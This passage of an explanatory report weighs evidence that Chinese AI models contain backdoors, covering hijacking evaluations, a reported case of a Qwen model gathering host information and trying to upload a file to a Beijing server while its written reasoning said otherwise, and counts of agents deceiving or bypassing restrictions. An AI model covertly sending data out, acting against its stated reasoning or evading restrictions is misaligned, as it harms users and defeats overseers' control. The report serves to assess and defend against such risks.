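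The fourth Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, had the lowest overall vulnerability score of all five. This is hard to explain if Chinese law or state pressure makes models sabotage American code, since Kimi's developer faces the same law and government. The results also don't fully fit the idea that political training causes the problem. MiniMax M2.5 refused 80% of politically sensitive tasks, compared with 54% for Qwen3-Coder, but its vulnerabilities rose less than Qwen3-Coder's when the user seemed to work for the US government. However, four models are too few to settle what causes the problem.

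Booz Allen says its evidence does not show backdoors or deliberate insertion, and calls the results a snapshot from one experiment. It still recommends that the US government block Chinese models from government systems by default. The firm does a lot of work for the government, so it has an interest in how officials see this risk.

### Later models

A newer Chinese model did much better in CAISI's tests. In *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), none of 31 publicly available hijacking attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai. When an automated attacker tailored its attacks to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed ones.

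That last comparison is uneven because CAISI tested the American models with the extra filters their developers put around them, but tested the Chinese models without any added filters. A company that ran the Chinese weights itself would also get them without added filters.

Some non-Chinese models also resist hijacking poorly. In the public competition that CAISI helped to analyse, people hijacked all 13 models at least once, and China's Kimi K2 resisted better than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

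Many other evaluations test for different dangers. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tests how well the model can attack other systems and whether it refuses to do so. The results provide little evidence about whether the model has a hidden flaw that could harm its own user.

Reuters has identified at least 20 studies and evaluations documenting deception, concealed failures or attempts to bypass restrictions by agents running on Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. There was no evidence that these agents had escaped their operators' control, though some agents at American companies had.

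### A Qwen model and a server in Beijing

In October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere reported behaviour that looked much more like a backdoor. It had asked Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. CNA's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) reports that the model instead gathered information about its host computer, then tried to upload a test file to an Alibaba server in Beijing. Its written reasoning had indicated that it would not do this. The upload failed because the test environment had no internet connection.

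The behaviour occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 actions. A tester would need to watch at least 300,000 actions to have a 95% chance of seeing it once. But Cohere points out that a service handling 10 million actions a week could have up to 100 attempts in that time.

Outside researchers suggested a harmless cause. Developers train agents in thousands of practice environments, and if many of Alibaba's environments saved files to the company's own servers, the model could have learned to do the same elsewhere. The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server* also reports criticism of how Cohere looked for the trigger. Cohere gave the model the start of a network command and let it fill in the rest, which could have steered it towards Alibaba's addresses. Cohere replied that the model had made its first attempt without being given part of a command.

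Cohere sells its own models to governments and competes with Qwen, so it could gain from distrust of Chinese models. But it published its raw logs and a script to reproduce the result. One sceptic who went through them was convinced that Qwen can invent suspicious web addresses, but found no confirmation of a backdoor, according to UA.News' *Cohere says Qwen tried to contact a server in China*.

Cohere could not tell whether the behaviour was deliberate and, according to The Vanguard USA's *Cohere says Alibaba Qwen3.8 tried a Beijing file upload* (2026), thinks nobody outside the lab that trained the model can. The weights were public, but the training environments that might have explained the behaviour were not.

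### What people feared and what inspectors found

| Case | Feared | Found | Effect on the fear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Huawei | Access for the Chinese state | Hundreds of basic flaws and other problems, which officials did not blame on the state | American concerns grew |
| H20 | Tracking and remote shutdown | No test results in the regulator's statement | Nvidia's denial did not settle the matter |
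| DeepSeek | Backdoors | Poor resistance to attack, and less secure code for some users | US restrictions continued |
| Qwen3.8 | Secret transfer of data to China | A rare attempt to send a test file, with no known motive | Early fears of espionage faded |

In none of these cases did inspectors publicly establish that someone had planted a flaw. How reassuring this is depends on how likely they were to find one. Let $p$ be the probability of a planted flaw before the inspection, and $d$ the chance that inspectors would recognise it if it were there. If they find none, the probability falls to

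$$\frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}$$

Suppose that, before an inspection, the probability that a system contains a planted flaw is 10%. If inspectors detect half of all planted flaws, finding none lowers that probability to about 5%. If they detect only one in twenty, finding none lowers it only to about 9.5%.

Huawei's inspectors searched source code for years, although doubts about the binaries lowered their chances of finding a backdoor. The tests of DeepSeek were much less likely to find one. CAISI measured resistance to known kinds of attack, and CrowdStrike tried only descriptions that its researchers had thought of. Neither reported systematically searching the weights for unknown triggers, as Microsoft's scanner attempts to do. Their failure to find a backdoor is therefore weak evidence that DeepSeek has none.

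Governments also restrict products over concerns that inspection cannot resolve. In July 2020 Britain decided to remove Huawei equipment from its 5G networks by the end of 2027, citing the effect of US sanctions on the company's supplies, not a newly discovered backdoor. In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products. A government may reasonably want to avoid depending on a rival's technology even if it is sound today, because the supplier could change it in a later update.

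Fear of hidden weaknesses faded fastest in the Qwen case, where Cohere published evidence that doubters could check. Alibaba could help settle the remaining doubts by publishing the relevant training environments, so that others could see whether those environments routinely saved files to servers in Beijing.
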